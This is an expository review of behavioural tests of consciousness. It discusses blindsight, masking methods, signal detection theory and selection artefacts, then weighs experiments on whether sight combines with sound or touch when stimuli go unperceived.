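# Cross-modal integration, context sensitivity and flexible recombination as behavioural tests of consciousness

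## Why success on a single task is weak evidence of consciousness

A behavioural test of consciousness is a task on which success counts as evidence of conscious experience. Healthy adults can usually tell an experimenter what they see and hear. Infants, many patients with brain damage and all other animals cannot, so researchers look for behaviour that would be hard to produce without experience. Several of the proposed tests are fairly demanding. They involve combining information from different senses (cross-modal integration), responding to a thing according to its surroundings or the situation (context sensitivity), or joining known pieces in a way nobody has practised (flexible recombination). People often respond correctly to stimuli they say they never saw, so success on an easier test, which more species could pass, would be weak evidence of experience.

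Blindsight, the classic case, can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first enter the cortex. Patients deny seeing anything in the affected part of the visual field, yet they often do far better than chance when pressed to guess what is there. The most studied patient, GY, lost almost all of this area in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight and, by his own account, all vision to his right. As a boy he walked into lamp-posts. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) recounts that he can still tell which way a stimulus in his blind field is moving, in some conditions almost without error. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O.

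In people with intact brains, a stimulus hidden from view can still affect behaviour. In an experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea, arrowheads pointing left or right appeared on a screen before a target that participants had to locate. Even when another pattern immediately hid the arrowheads from view, they primed a response to the target in the direction they pointed. Birch (2020) describes this experiment in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* and also gives cases where there is no observer to ask. A rat's spinal cord, disconnected from the brain, can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus. So can the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons. Birch does not deny that a spinal cord or a worm might be conscious, but he thinks it would be credulous to conclude so from avoidance learning, even though an unpleasant experience is often among the causes of avoidance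 in humans.

A correct response shows that information about the stimulus reached whatever produced the response, but not whether anyone experienced the stimulus. The harder tests are an attempt to find tasks that humans can't do without awareness. Whether such tasks exist is an empirical question, and the relevant experiments are easy to get wrong.

### What the tests are meant to detect

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or having experiences. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, illustrate the difference with a driver who misses a branch on a dark road. The driver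 may have had no experience of the branch, or may have experienced it without that content reaching the systems that control decisions and steering.

Behavioural tests measure access, so they are evidence about phenomenal consciousness only if the two occur together. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. Some hold that we experience more than we can access. Others hold that experience without access does not exist, or that nobody could ever detect it.

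The main scientific theories also differ on what integration has to do with the matter:

- On global workspace theory, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once, while unconscious processing stays mostly in local circuits. Joining signals from distant systems, such as sight and hearing, should therefore need consciousness of at least one of them.
- On recurrent processing theory, consciousness depends on signals that travel back within the sensory areas. That suggests a link with integration inside a single sense, such as grouping the parts of a figure, and gives broadcast across the brain no special role.
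- Higher-order theories make a state conscious when the person also represents being in that state. Integration could then go on without consciousness, and the abilities to watch would be those of judging one's own perceptions.
- Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the amount of information a system integrates as a whole, and places it in the brain region where that amount, written Φ, is greatest. No other theory binds the two so closely, but since Φ belongs to the physical organisation of a system, behaviour is at best indirect evidence of it.

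Birch explains why picking the best theory of consciousness and applying it directly to animals, without behavioural tests, makes little progress. Human reports are good evidence that a complete human broadcast network is enough for consciousness. But no other animal has the complete network, which includes systems for language and social reasoning, and global workspace theory has no rule for how much of it can be missing. Theories with weaker requirements would cover more animals, but their evidence comes from people who cannot report their experiences, such as children born with most of the cortex missing.

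### Removing awareness and checking that it is gone

To find out which abilities depend on awareness, experimenters present stimuli that participants perceive on some occasions and miss on others. The most common method is masking, which hides a briefly shown stimulus by presenting another just before or after it. For example, in *Semantic and spatial congruency mould audiovisual integration depending on perceptual awareness*, Delong and Noppeney (2021) showed pictures for 24 milliseconds between two bursts of moving coloured patterns, 200 milliseconds before and 300 after. In continuous flash suppression, one eye receives a rapid series of high-contrast patterns while the other receives an ordinary image. The patterns suppress the image, which can stay invisible for much longer than a masked one. Some studies time how long the image takes to become visible, but this measure also depends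 on how readily people respond to what they are starting to see. Experimenters can also lower the contrast of a stimulus, crowd it with neighbours, or keep the participant busy with something else.

Nearly all of these methods alter the stimulus, which weakens the signals it evokes in the brain, as Mudrik and Deouell (2022) point out in *Neuroscientific Evidence for Processing Without Awareness*.

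Next, researchers check whether the observer was aware of the stimulus. A subjective measure is the observer's own account. The best-known one, the Perceptual Awareness Scale, has four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. Other researchers ask participants how confident they are in their answers, or let them bet money on them. An objective measure is the observer's accuracy when they have to choose, for example, whether the picture was a face or a house, or whether the line came first or second.

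Percentages mix up how well someone can tell two things apart with how readily they give one of the answers. Signal detection theory separates the two with a quantity called d′ (d-prime). For an observer who says whether a faint line is present,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of "yes" answers when the line is there, the false-alarm rate is the share when it is not, and z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who says yes on 84% of trials with a line and 16% of trials without has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A warier person with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms has 0 − (−2) = 2 as well. The two see equally well and differ only in their criterion, the amount of evidence they require before saying yes. An observer who says yes equally often in both cases has a d′ of zero.

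Many researchers count a stimulus as unseen only if the observer reports seeing nothing and also performs at chance on a direct question about it. Mudrik and Deouell note that even this combined test can err in either direction. Accurate guesses may come from unconscious processing, as seems to happen in blindsight, so requiring chance performance (d′ = 0) may exclude the unconscious processing that researchers want to study. And if the question comes too late, the observer may have seen the stimulus and forgotten it.

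The argument for a test of consciousness depends on comparing two abilities, one demanding and one simple. People have both when they are aware of a stimulus, but only the simple one when they are not. In one of Birch's examples, people unaware of how a tone and a puff of air to the eye were related could still learn to associate them when the two overlapped in time, but not when a silent gap separated them. If the simple ability had failed too, the stimulus might just have stopped having any effect. Because it survived, the experimenter can say that the stimulus still had an effect and that the demanding ability needed awareness.

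The next step extends the argument from humans to an animal that has the demanding ability. A critic can accept the claims about humans and still reply that the animal does the same thing without experience. This is why Birch looks for a cluster of abilities that conscious perception makes easier (his facilitation hypothesis), rather than relying on any one. But the human half of the argument needs examining first.

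### Choosing participants after the fact

A hypothetical study tests whether people can match a sound to a picture they do not consciously see. Everyone does the matching task and a check task, in which they name which of two pictures appeared. The experimenter keeps only those who scored at chance on the check, finds that as a group they still match sounds to pictures, and concludes that matching happens without awareness.

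Delong and Noppeney explain that people picked for low scores will include many who can do the task but had a bad run, because a score is the observer's true accuracy plus measurement error. An observer whose true accuracy on a two-way choice is 55% should get 22 out of 40 trials right on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 3.1. The probability that she gets 20 or fewer right is about 0.32. Out of a hundred such observers, about 32 would therefore score 50% or less. Their average would be around 46%, which would look like convincing evidence that they saw nothing. If the same 32 were tested again, they would average about 55%, because the selection picked out bad luck as well as low ability, and the bad luck would not repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

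A longer check helps, because over 400 trials the same observer has only about one chance in forty of scoring 50% or less. Delong and Noppeney recommend a better method, which is to choose the participants on one set of trials and measure them on another. The same problem arises when an experimenter selects trials, pictures or conditions, and when the selection is based on visibility ratings, for instance by keeping only people who called every picture invisible.

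A related mistake is to treat a score that does not differ significantly from chance as proof that the observer performed at chance. Some researchers now report a Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. By a common convention, values between one third and three are inconclusive. A score of exactly 20 out of 40 fits pure guessing only about 1.2 times better than it fits a true accuracy of 55%.

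These errors all put partly aware people in the "unaware" group, which makes unconscious processing look more capable than it is. So finding integration in such a group gives little reason to drop the idea that integration needs awareness.

### Faint experiences that go unreported

Phillips, a philosopher, thinks blindsight patients have conscious vision in the "blind" field. He thinks this vision is severely degraded and unlike ordinary vision, and that the patients are very cautious about calling it seeing.

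An observer with a d′ of 2 could be so wary that she says yes on only 16% of trials with a line and 0.1% of trials without one. She would then deny seeing 84% of the lines. If the line is instead shown in one of two time intervals and she is asked which, she only has to pick the stronger of two impressions, so her wariness no longer matters and she will be right about 92% of the time. Someone who knew only her denials and her guesses would think she had blindsight. GY's caution is about this large. Azzopardi and Cowey measured how far his criterion was from a neutral setting, and found a distance of around 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was there and around zero when he chose between intervals.

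If caution is the explanation, changing the question should change the answers, and it does. Stoerig and Barth flashed bright spots in GY's blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something; he hardly ever pressed. When they told him to press when he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the field. Weiskrantz reported the same of another patient, EY. In an experiment where GY knew in advance where black discs would flash, he was 98% and 97% correct at two locations and reported awareness on 65% and 62% of the trials. In other conditions, he said he was not aware of these stimuli.

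Phillips also challenges an inference similar to those behind integration tests. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the place where a striped patch had *not* appeared. In his sighted field, he did better as the contrast rose. In his blind field, at high contrast, he named the place where it *had* appeared 62% of the time, nearly as often as when they asked him for that place (64%). They concluded that the information was unconscious because he could not use it to override his usual response. Phillips offers a more mundane explanation. GY may follow his strongest impression by default and switch to the opposite answer only when he is sure he has seen the patch. Because his criterion is so high, he would almost never switch in the blind field. A failure of flexible control can therefore result from caution about a faint experience.

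Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. In other cases, they argue that a vague sense that something happened cannot explain how a patient tells one specific feature from another, and that this sense may come from other cues, such as the patient's own eye movements. Their best evidence is a study by Persaud and colleagues in which the blindsight patient GY was shown weaker stimuli in his good field, so that he was equally accurate in both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. General caution is unlikely to explain this difference, because he was just as willing to bet on his answers in the blind field. However, he could not tell which of his answers there were correct from trial to trial.

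Phillips responds to the matched scores by arguing that equal accuracy does not mean equal vision. A colour-blind person can read a traffic light by the position of the lamp, and someone who cannot perceive shapes can read it by colour. If the blind field looks different to GY, he may well apply a different standard when reporting what he sees there. Michel and Lau doubt that people can easily keep separate criteria for separate places, and they cite evidence that ordinary observers cannot. They also propose a second kind of criterion, inside the perceptual system, which a signal must pass before there is any experience to report. For example, neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, but people do not see a faint elephant as a result.

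Phillips considers the second criterion unnecessary, and he can fairly point out how much GY's reports changed with the wording of the instructions. But the 43-to-3 difference, with equal betting, is hard for him to explain. He can do so only by supposing that GY's experiences differ from ordinary vision in a way that affects GY's reports but not his bets. The dispute is unresolved, and it would be rash to base a test of consciousness on either position.

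Even if Phillips is right, his argument does not defeat the case against single tasks, because it covers only voluntary discrimination, not reflexes or priming. Masked priming faces a similar objection, since people who are unsure whether they saw a weak stimulus tend to say they did not, as Michel notes in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*. The objection does not apply to the disconnected spinal cord, which makes no reports that such caution could distort.

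### Stronger signals and more attention

The remaining problem is that differences in signal strength can make consciousness look more useful than it is. In "Consciousness Doesn't Do That", Michel argues that most experiments confuse awareness of a stimulus with the strength of its signal, meaning how well a given perceiver can discriminate it. People are usually conscious of strong signals and often miss weak ones. If an ability works with seen stimuli and fails with unseen ones, the difference in strength could explain the whole result. Schwitzgebel (2026) examines the argument in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, and Michel replies in the comments.

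Michel imagines a deliberately silly experiment in which participants close their eyes on some of the trials. Every visual ability would seem to require consciousness, because the experiment would be comparing vision with no vision. He thinks heavy masking is often not much better. He says he could easily design a study that found no unconscious Pavlovian conditioning (simple learning that one stimulus predicts another) by cutting the contrast until the stimulus was barely visible, then following it with a strong mask. The result would be worthless, since gentler methods have provided good evidence that such learning occurs unconsciously.

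If priming survives when a harder task fails, at least some signal got through. But that signal may still have been too weak to support the harder task. Similarly, a photograph taken at dusk may show a street but be too dark for anyone to read the street sign, which does not imply that reading signs takes a special faculty that recognising streets can do without.

Attention raises a similar difficulty. People tend to attend to what they see, so an advantage for seen stimuli may come from attention rather than awareness. Koch and Tsuchiya show in *Attention and consciousness* that the two can occur separately. GY detects targets in his blind field faster when a cue directs his attention to them, even when the cue is also in the blind field. Unseen masked words can produce priming, but in one study they did so only when participants were attending to the word and its target. If the experiment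 had drawn their attention elsewhere, it would have found no priming and seemed to prove that word priming needs awareness. Awareness may also occur with little or no attention. People busy with a demanding task at the centre of the screen can still tell whether a scene at the edge contains an animal, and they report seeing the scene, if indistinctly.

The usual remedy for the signal problem is performance matching. Experimenters look for two conditions in which people are equally accurate but report different amounts of awareness, then ask what else differs. Lau and Passingham did this with masked squares and diamonds. People were equally accurate whether the mask came 33 or 104 milliseconds after the shape, but they reported seeing the shape less often at the shorter delay. Accuracy has to be equal by design, and Morales and colleagues warn that analysing only the correct trials of an ordinary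 experiment is no substitute. Sorting trials by report does not make the two groups comparable either. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, show that a shift of criterion changes the average signal strength of both the "seen" and the "unseen" trials. An observer who becomes stricter moves middling signals from the "seen" group, where they were among the weakest, to the "unseen" group, where they are among the strongest, so both averages go up.

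Matching also has limits. Jannati and Di Lollo pointed out that in Lau and Passingham's study the shape and mask fuse into one object at the short delay but look like two separate objects at the long one, so people may simply have been describing different sights. Phillips's traffic light example illustrates the same problem. Morales and colleagues suggest combining several designs whose flaws do not overlap, and do not claim that any single design avoids such problems.

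Schwitzgebel raises a more basic objection, that matching may remove part of what the experiment is supposed to study. It would be like testing whether height helps in basketball while holding bone length constant. Height would still vary a little, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, but comparing the same players at those two times would be a poor way to find out what height does. If global workspace theory is right, being able to discriminate a stimulus may be part of being conscious of it, and holding discrimination constant would be the same sort of mistake. Using the method as evidence against that theory would also be circular, since the method is safe only if the theory is false.

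Michel replies that a workspace theorist must also allow for some unconscious discrimination, so differences that arise before information enters the workspace should still count as a confound. He adds that the separations at issue are large, and that some effects of awareness, including differences in betting, remain after performance is matched. Lau makes a more basic objection, that anyone who counts the ability to discriminate as a component of consciousness is studying what used to be called perception and has dropped the phenomenal consciousness that made the subject interesting.

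How closely to match seen and unseen stimuli therefore depends partly on what one means by consciousness, and no experiment alone will settle it. Michel also makes a weaker demand, which Schwitzgebel accepts almost entirely. Before anyone takes a failure with unseen stimuli as a sign that an ability needs consciousness, the experiment must show that those stimuli were still registered strongly enough to give unconscious processing a fair chance of success.

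## Combining sight with sound or touch when a stimulus is not consciously perceived

According to global workspace theory, unconscious signals stay mostly within their own sensory system. A sound that someone hears may therefore affect how she processes a picture she does not see, but the unseen picture should have little effect on what she hears or where she hears it. An experiment that hides one of two stimuli tests the theory only if it measures the hidden stimulus's effect on the perceived one, and an experiment that hides both is a stricter test.

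### Unseen flashes and the location of sounds

People watching a ventriloquist hear the voice as coming from the dummy. Similarly, in the laboratory, when a flash and a burst of noise occur at the same time but a few degrees apart, listeners place the noise nearer to the flash than it was. The brain appears to average the two positions, giving more weight to the more reliable sense, which for location is usually vision.

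Delong, Aller and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Flashes Alter Perceived Sound Location*, played participants a short burst of noise from the left, the centre or the right. On most trials, a small grey disc flashed at the same moment, three degrees to the left or right, and the patterns used for continuous flash suppression hid it about 60% of the time. Participants said where the noise came from, how clearly they saw the disc, and whether it was in the upper or lower half of the display. The last question was the objective check on awareness. Because it concerned height, the answer could not simply carry over into the answer about where the noise came from.

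To measure the ventriloquist effect, the experimenters scored "left" as −1, "centre" as 0 and "right" as 1, and calculated

shift = average answer with the flash on the right − average answer with the flash on the left.

A listener who ignored the flash would have a shift of 0, and one who always followed it would have a shift of 2. The average shift was 0.52 for flashes that participants saw and 0.08 for flashes they did not see. A shift of 0.08 would result if moving the flash from left to right moved the answer one position to the right in 8 out of 100 trials. In a second experiment, the brightness of the disc stayed constant, so seen and unseen flashes were physically identical. The average shift was 0.51 for seen flashes and 0.09 for unseen ones.

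Participants were slightly better than chance at judging the height of flashes they called invisible (51% and 54% correct in the two experiments). Delong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only those people who were individually no better than chance, 28 in the first experiment and 13 in the second. The shift barely changed, so the selection can't have created it. But they concede that choosing people on the same trials invites regression to the mean. Someone at chance on height could also still have had a faint impression of which side the disc was on, because its possible positions were six degrees apart horizontally but only 2.4 degrees apart vertically.

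The difference between 0.5 and 0.08 is harder to interpret because the data fit two explanations. Neurons are noisy, so the same flash evokes a stronger response on some trials than on others, and a stronger response could both make the flash easier to see and signal its position more precisely. Delong and colleagues accept this as one explanation. The other is that seen flashes also engage areas higher in the cortex where many neurons respond to both senses.

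A sound can also affect whether people report seeing a suppressed flash. Aller, Giani and colleagues (2015), in *A spatially collocated sound thrusts a flash into awareness*, found that observers called the flash visible 1.8 percentage points more often when a beep came from the same side than when it came from the opposite side. Every trial contained a flash, so the study had no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′, and the beep may only have made people more willing to say they saw something. Even if the beep did make the flash more visible, global workspace theory allows for this, because the observers heard the beep.

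Some evidence comes from a patient who could not see the visual stimuli in an experiment because of posterior cortical atrophy, a degenerative disease that mainly affects the back of the brain. The patient still reacted faster and less variably when a sound accompanied a visual stimulus, much as healthy people did, even though the pairing had no previously learned meaning. However, the task required only a quick reaction to any stimulus, so it tested about the simplest form of integration possible.

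### Whether the picture and the sound match in meaning

A flash gives the brain little information beyond its location. Delong and Noppeney replaced the flash with pictures of a bird, a car, a dog, a guitar or a phone, to find out whether the perceived location of a bark shifts further towards a dog than towards a guitar. Forty-four people took part in each of two experiments. A picture appeared 2.5 degrees to the left or right while headphones played a sound that seemed to come from one side or the other. The sound either belonged to the pictured object or did not. In half of the trials, a picture of a daffodil, which makes no sound, appeared on the opposite side. Participants said whether the sound came from the left or the right.

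In the first experiment, the pictures were not hidden and had a large effect on where listeners placed the sound. With a single picture that did not match the sound, a typical listener's accuracy, estimated from the fitted statistical model, was about 89% when the picture was on the same side as the sound and 27% when it was on the opposite side. With a matching picture, it was 91% and 19%. The drop from 27% to 19% reflects a stronger ventriloquist effect, with listeners placing the sound at the picture more often. Meaning mattered more when the daffodil was also shown, giving the sound two possible sources.

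The second experiment masked the pictures, and participants rated how visible each one was. When they reported no image at all and the picture did not match the sound, the model's estimate is about 67% correct if the picture was on the same side as the sound and 62% if it was on the opposite side. For pictures they had at least glimpsed, the estimates are 69% and 53%. Unseen pictures still shifted where participants heard the sounds, though much less than seen ones did.

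A match in meaning between picture and sound made no detectable difference to the influence of unseen pictures, and a Bayes factor of about 5 favours no effect. The evidence that meaning mattered for seen pictures is weaker. A match made listeners more accurate when the picture was on the same side as the sound but, unlike in the first experiment, did not reliably mislead them when the picture was on the opposite side. The difference between seen and unseen pictures had a p-value of 0.022, which rose to 0.071 after correction for the number of effects tested, and a Bayes factor of 3.85, not far above the usual threshold of 3.

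The experiment also does not show that the brain registered an unseen dog as a dog. The pull on the sound shows only that some information about position got through. Participants had to name each picture from five options, and when they saw nothing they tended to name whatever they had heard. This raised their scores when the sound matched the picture and pushed them below the 20% chance level when it did not. On these trials, the people who did best with matching sounds tended to do worst with mismatching ones (a correlation of −0.85 across participants), whereas for seen pictures the same people did well with both. Chen and Spence had reported that hearing a bark helps people identify a masked picture of a dog. The naming results suggest that at least part of such an improvement may come from guessing based on the sound.

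Emotion may combine across the senses differently from object identity. Stienen, Tanaka and de Gelder (2011), in *Emotional Voice and Emotional Body Postures Influence Each Other*, had people classify masked body postures as happy or angry while ignoring an emotional voice. Their answers depended on whether the voice matched the posture, regardless of how visible the posture was. People unsure of what they saw may again have answered according to what they heard. In a second experiment, participants classified the voice and ignored the masked posture. Stienen and colleagues concluded that voice and posture influence each other independently of visual awareness. If they are right, some kinds of meaning, as well as position, can cross between the senses unconsciously.

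### Lips that change what people hear

In the McGurk effect, a person who hears the syllable "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" often perceives "da". Neither the sound nor the mouth movement is "da", so the percept can only come from combining them. This is much clearer evidence of integration than a faster reaction or a better guess.

The McGurk illusion disappears when the observer does not consciously see the lips. Palmer and Ramsey (2012) and Ching, Kim and Davis (2019) both found this when they suppressed the moving face from awareness. Delong and Noppeney, who cite both studies, suggest that the ventriloquist effect survives because it needs only a rough position, whereas the McGurk effect requires the brain to extract fine details of speech from both senses before combining them.

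Suppressed lip movements still have some influence on how people respond. Palmer and Ramsey also hid two moving mouths while playing speech that matched one of them. People were then better at reporting a faint striped patch when it appeared where the matching mouth had been than where the other had been. In another team's experiment, people responded faster to a spoken word when a suppressed face was saying it. *Suppressed visual looming stimuli are not integrated with auditory looming signals* (Moors, Huygelier and colleagues, 2015) describes both results in its review of earlier work.

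So the brain can detect that a voice and a mouth go together, and use this to direct attention, without the mouth changing what the person hears. Shared rhythm might be enough to match the voice to the mouth. Telling "ga" from "ba" by sight requires the exact shape of the mouth at a particular moment, and suppression may well remove that detail. The McGurk effect could therefore be lost because fusing the senses requires awareness, or because too little detail about the lips remains for unconscious processing to use.

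### Sounds that match an approaching object

Many claims that the senses combine during suppression rely on breakthrough times. For example, a picture of a rose becomes visible sooner when the observer smells roses, and a talking face becomes visible sooner when the voice matches. Moors and colleagues point out that the matching smell or voice may only speed up the response to a picture that is already becoming visible. The same doubt applies to sound symbolism. Most people match the invented word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a spiky one, but the evidence that this matching occurs during suppression also rests largely on breakthrough times.

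Moors and colleagues kept the presentation time fixed and varied the contrast instead. They measured the contrast at which observers could tell, on 75% of trials, whether a suppressed pattern was above or below the centre. If a sound strengthened the pattern while it was still hidden, observers should need less contrast. The pattern was a set of rings that expanded once a second, as if approaching. Such looming patterns often signal danger, and earlier work had shown that they hold attention well when paired with a sound.

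In the first experiment, short tones at the peak of each expansion gave no clear advantage over the silent pattern (a Bayes factor of 0.41, which is inconclusive). The second experiment added tones that were out of step with the rings, and its results were also inconclusive. In the third, new observers heard a sound that swelled continuously with the pattern, and the data favoured no effect by about five to one. The fourth repeated the second with new observers, and the differences went in the opposite direction. When Moors and colleagues pooled the second and fourth experiments, the data favoured no difference by eight to one.

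Only the third experiment gave positive evidence of no effect by itself. It was also the only one that simply asked observers whether they had seen the pattern, so its result, unlike the others, could depend on how readily they reported seeing it. But even a clean null result would not show that combining the senses requires consciousness of both stimuli. The observers heard the sounds, and according to global workspace theory, a conscious sound can influence an unseen pattern.

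Moors and colleagues suggest that whether touch or sound can affect a suppressed image depends on where in the brain the two signals combine. They cite experiments in which touching a grooved surface shortened the suppression of a visual pattern, but only when the orientation and spacing of the pattern's stripes were close to those of the grooves. Early visual areas represent these features, and a suppressed image still reaches those areas. Combining sight and sound may depend more on the superior temporal sulcus, a region further along the cortex that a suppressed image may never reach. Moors and colleagues offer this as speculation, but it would explain why touch sometimes affects a suppressed image when sound does not, without giving consciousness any role.

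### Two digits, neither of them perceived

In all the experiments so far, the participant was aware of one of the two stimuli. A defender of global workspace theory can say that the perceived one did the work. Faivre, Mudrik and colleagues (2014), in *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*, tried to remove that option by hiding both. Each trial went as follows:

1. A written digit (2, 4, 6 or 8) appeared for 30 milliseconds between two masks.
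2. At about the same time, headphones played a spoken digit very quietly between bursts of scrambled speech. It was either the same digit or a different one.
3. A written letter and a spoken letter followed, both easy to perceive.
4. Participants said as quickly as they could whether the two letters were the same.
5. They then said whether the two digits had been the same, which served as the check on awareness.

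If the brain had registered the relation between the digits, that might affect how quickly people judged the letters. For instance, people might answer "same" faster after two matching digits. The relation can't be determined from either digit alone, so any such effect would depend on both.

Before the hidden trials, participants did 96 trials on which they perceived the digits clearly. They responded between 230 and 310 milliseconds faster when the digits and the letters had the same relation. In the main experiment, with 21 people and both digits hidden, responses were 59 milliseconds faster with matching relations when the letters were the same (p = 0.04). When the letters were different, responses were 32 milliseconds slower with matching relations, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Averaged over both kinds of letter pair, there was no reliable priming.

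This pattern differs somewhat from the one the experiment was designed to detect. When the letters differed, a negative effect means that people were faster after *matching* digits, as they were when the letters were the same. Matching digits seem to have sped up all responses a little, rather than making "same" responses easier and "different" responses harder. In a further experiment that hid only the spoken digit, responses were instead somewhat faster after *mismatching* digits. Faivre and colleagues list several possible reasons for the reversal, such as the drop in volume between the practice and the hidden trials, but they do not test them. The results still suggest that some process registered whether the digits matched, but the effect is not secure because its direction changed between experiments.

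The check on awareness was fairly reliable. Participants judged the hidden digits correctly on 47% of trials, slightly but significantly below chance, and Faivre and colleagues excluded nobody from the main experiment for scoring too high, so regression to the mean is not a concern. Participants in control experiments also performed at chance when asked about the digits immediately, in case people had perceived and forgotten them. However, the question was about the relation between the digits, so someone who consciously heard "six" but did not see the written digit would also have been at chance. Faivre and colleagues reply that participants said afterwards that they had perceived none of the digits.

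Another 22 people did only the hidden trials, without conscious practice, and showed no reliable priming. Noel, Wallace and Blake (2015) highlight this result in a commentary in *Cognitive Neuroscience*, noting that sight and sound combined outside awareness only after conscious exposure to the pairs. Faivre and colleagues think that practice either improved the processing of each digit separately or established a way of comparing them that could later work without awareness. The evidence that practice made the difference is weaker than it looks. Without practice, the estimated effect for same letters was 25 milliseconds, with a confidence interval from −17 to 67, which includes the 59 milliseconds found after practice. This interval is hard to reconcile with the reported Bayes factor of 0.21 in favour of no effect.

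Delong and Noppeney raise a more fundamental objection, that nothing in this task requires the brain to combine the digits into one percept. Two different processes would give the same result:

- Integration: written 6 + spoken "six" → one audiovisual representation of six → faster response.
- Comparison: written 6 → the number six, and separately spoken "six" → the number six; the two numbers agree → faster response.

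In the second case, the brain identifies the digit from each sense separately, then checks whether the two match. It does not combine them into a new percept like the "da" of the McGurk effect.

Faivre and colleagues define multisensory integration broadly enough to include judgements about whether a sight and a sound match, so the disagreement is partly about what the term means. But the comparison interpretation would still be a problem for a strict form of global workspace theory, because information from the eyes and ears has to be brought together before it can be compared. If neither digit was conscious, this happened without a global broadcast. Workspace theorists can allow for this, since some neurons outside the workspace respond to more than one sense, but they can then no longer treat every interaction between the senses as a sign of consciousness.

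The later experiment by Ching, Kim and Davis used McGurk speech rather than digits, so it does not settle whether the digit effect is real. It did lead them to draw a similar distinction. According to *Unconscious multisensory integration* (Frumento, Preatoni and colleagues, 2024), Ching and colleagues suspect that information from each sense may persist separately and influence a later response without the brain fusing the two.

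### A light and a touch on the same foot

Frumento and colleagues looked for fusion with a different method. People wearing a virtual-reality headset saw a circle appear on the foot of their virtual body, felt a weak electrical pulse at the same place on their real foot, or both. After two such events in a row, they said which was stronger.

This task has a standard mathematical model. Suppose that someone can just notice a difference of size V in the light and a difference of size T in the touch. If the brain combines the two senses as well as possible, giving each a weight according to its reliability, the smallest difference she can notice with both is

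VT / √(V² + T²).

When people could clearly perceive the stimuli, V was 3.01 and T was 2.95, so the model predicts 2.1. The measured value was 1.86, and accuracy rose from about 70% with either sense alone to 79% with both. These results are good evidence that the brain combined the light and the touch.

The experimenters then made both stimuli 15% weaker than the level at which each person could detect them, and the model no longer fitted the data. With light and touch together, people chose the stronger event correctly on 55% of trials, just significantly above chance (p = 0.04). Their accuracy with either sense alone was not significantly above chance. Frumento and colleagues interpret this as unconscious integration. But only eight people did the task, and they were not significantly more accurate with both senses than with one (p = 0.67). One result can be significant and another not,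 even when the two hardly differ. Two stimuli also give people two chances to detect useful information, so accuracy could improve slightly without the brain combining the senses.

Frumento and colleagues also recorded brain activity in twelve people. They found no sign of integration with a conventional analysis. When they separated the signal into four components, one, over the temporal and parietal regions, responded differently to the combined stimuli than to either stimulus alone, between about 190 and 260 milliseconds after an undetected stimulus. They call their evidence preliminary. They note that the detectable stimuli were physically stronger than the undetectable ones, so the model's better fit to the detectable stimuli may have nothing to do with awareness. They propose using stimuli exactly at threshold, so that people would detect the same stimulus about half the time.

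### Conflicts between the senses and conflicts between actions

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella thinks the function of consciousness is to let tendencies to act influence one another when they compete for control of the muscles we move voluntarily, rather than to combine the senses. Someone holding her breath under water feels both the urge to breathe and the intention not to, and someone carrying a hot dish to the table feels the urge to drop it. In the ventriloquist and McGurk effects, by contrast, the brain resolves a conflict between sight and hearing without the person noticing it. She simply hears the dummy talk, or hears "da".

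His examples show that people need not be aware of the process of combining stimuli, but not whether they need to be aware of the stimuli themselves. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014), in *Information integration without awareness*, call integration "implicit" when people perceive the stimuli but do not notice that they are combining them, and reserve "unconscious" for cases where people do not perceive the stimuli. The McGurk effect shows that an ability can be automatic and still depend on conscious perception of the stimuli. Nobody notices the brain reconciling the lips with the voice, yet the illusion disappears when the lips are hidden.

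Morsella's point does rule out arguing that consciousness must do the unifying because ordinary experience is unified. A cross-modal test has to be based on something that fails without awareness, so a flash shifting where a sound seems to come from is a poor test. An animal that turned towards a flash when it heard a nearby noise would be showing an effect that also occurs in people when they do not see the flash. Faster reactions to paired stimuli are also a poor test, given the results from the patient with posterior cortical atrophy.

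The McGurk effect is the best candidate among these experiments, but nobody should rely on it until experimenters have made a fairer comparison. They would need to suppress a talking face just enough that people report not seeing it, while their forced guesses still distinguish a mouth saying "ga" from one saying "ba". They would also need to show that the same hidden face can still shift the apparent location of the voice. If people then heard an unaltered "ba", lack of detail in the signal would be a much less convincing explanation for the missing effect. The effect is also hard to use with other species because it depends on categories of speech. An animal version would require two calls that the animal reliably treats as a third when it sees one and hears the other.

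The effect of meaning on the ventriloquist illusion would be easier to adapt for animals, because an animal only has to turn towards a sound. Researchers could measure whether the perceived location of a call shifts further towards a picture of the species that makes it than towards a picture of something else. The human result is still fragile, and researchers would have to repeat it using hidden pictures with evidence that the brain processes their identity, for instance because they prime the naming of a later picture.

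## Learning and recognising things across the senses

In the ventriloquist and McGurk effects, two senses receive signals at about the same moment and the brain combines them immediately. Memory can also link the senses. Someone who hears a kettle whistle every morning before drinking tea comes to expect the taste, and someone who has only seen a friend's keys can find them by touch at the bottom of a bag.

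A whistle has nothing in common with the taste of tea, so a person can learn to connect them only by experiencing them together. Keys have the same shape whether seen or felt, so a person who has only seen them can recognise them by touch. Researchers call this cross-modal recognition, and to demonstrate it they must show that it works without any training in the second sense. The ventriloquist effect is only a weighting of two senses by their reliability, and involves no new pairing or remembered object.

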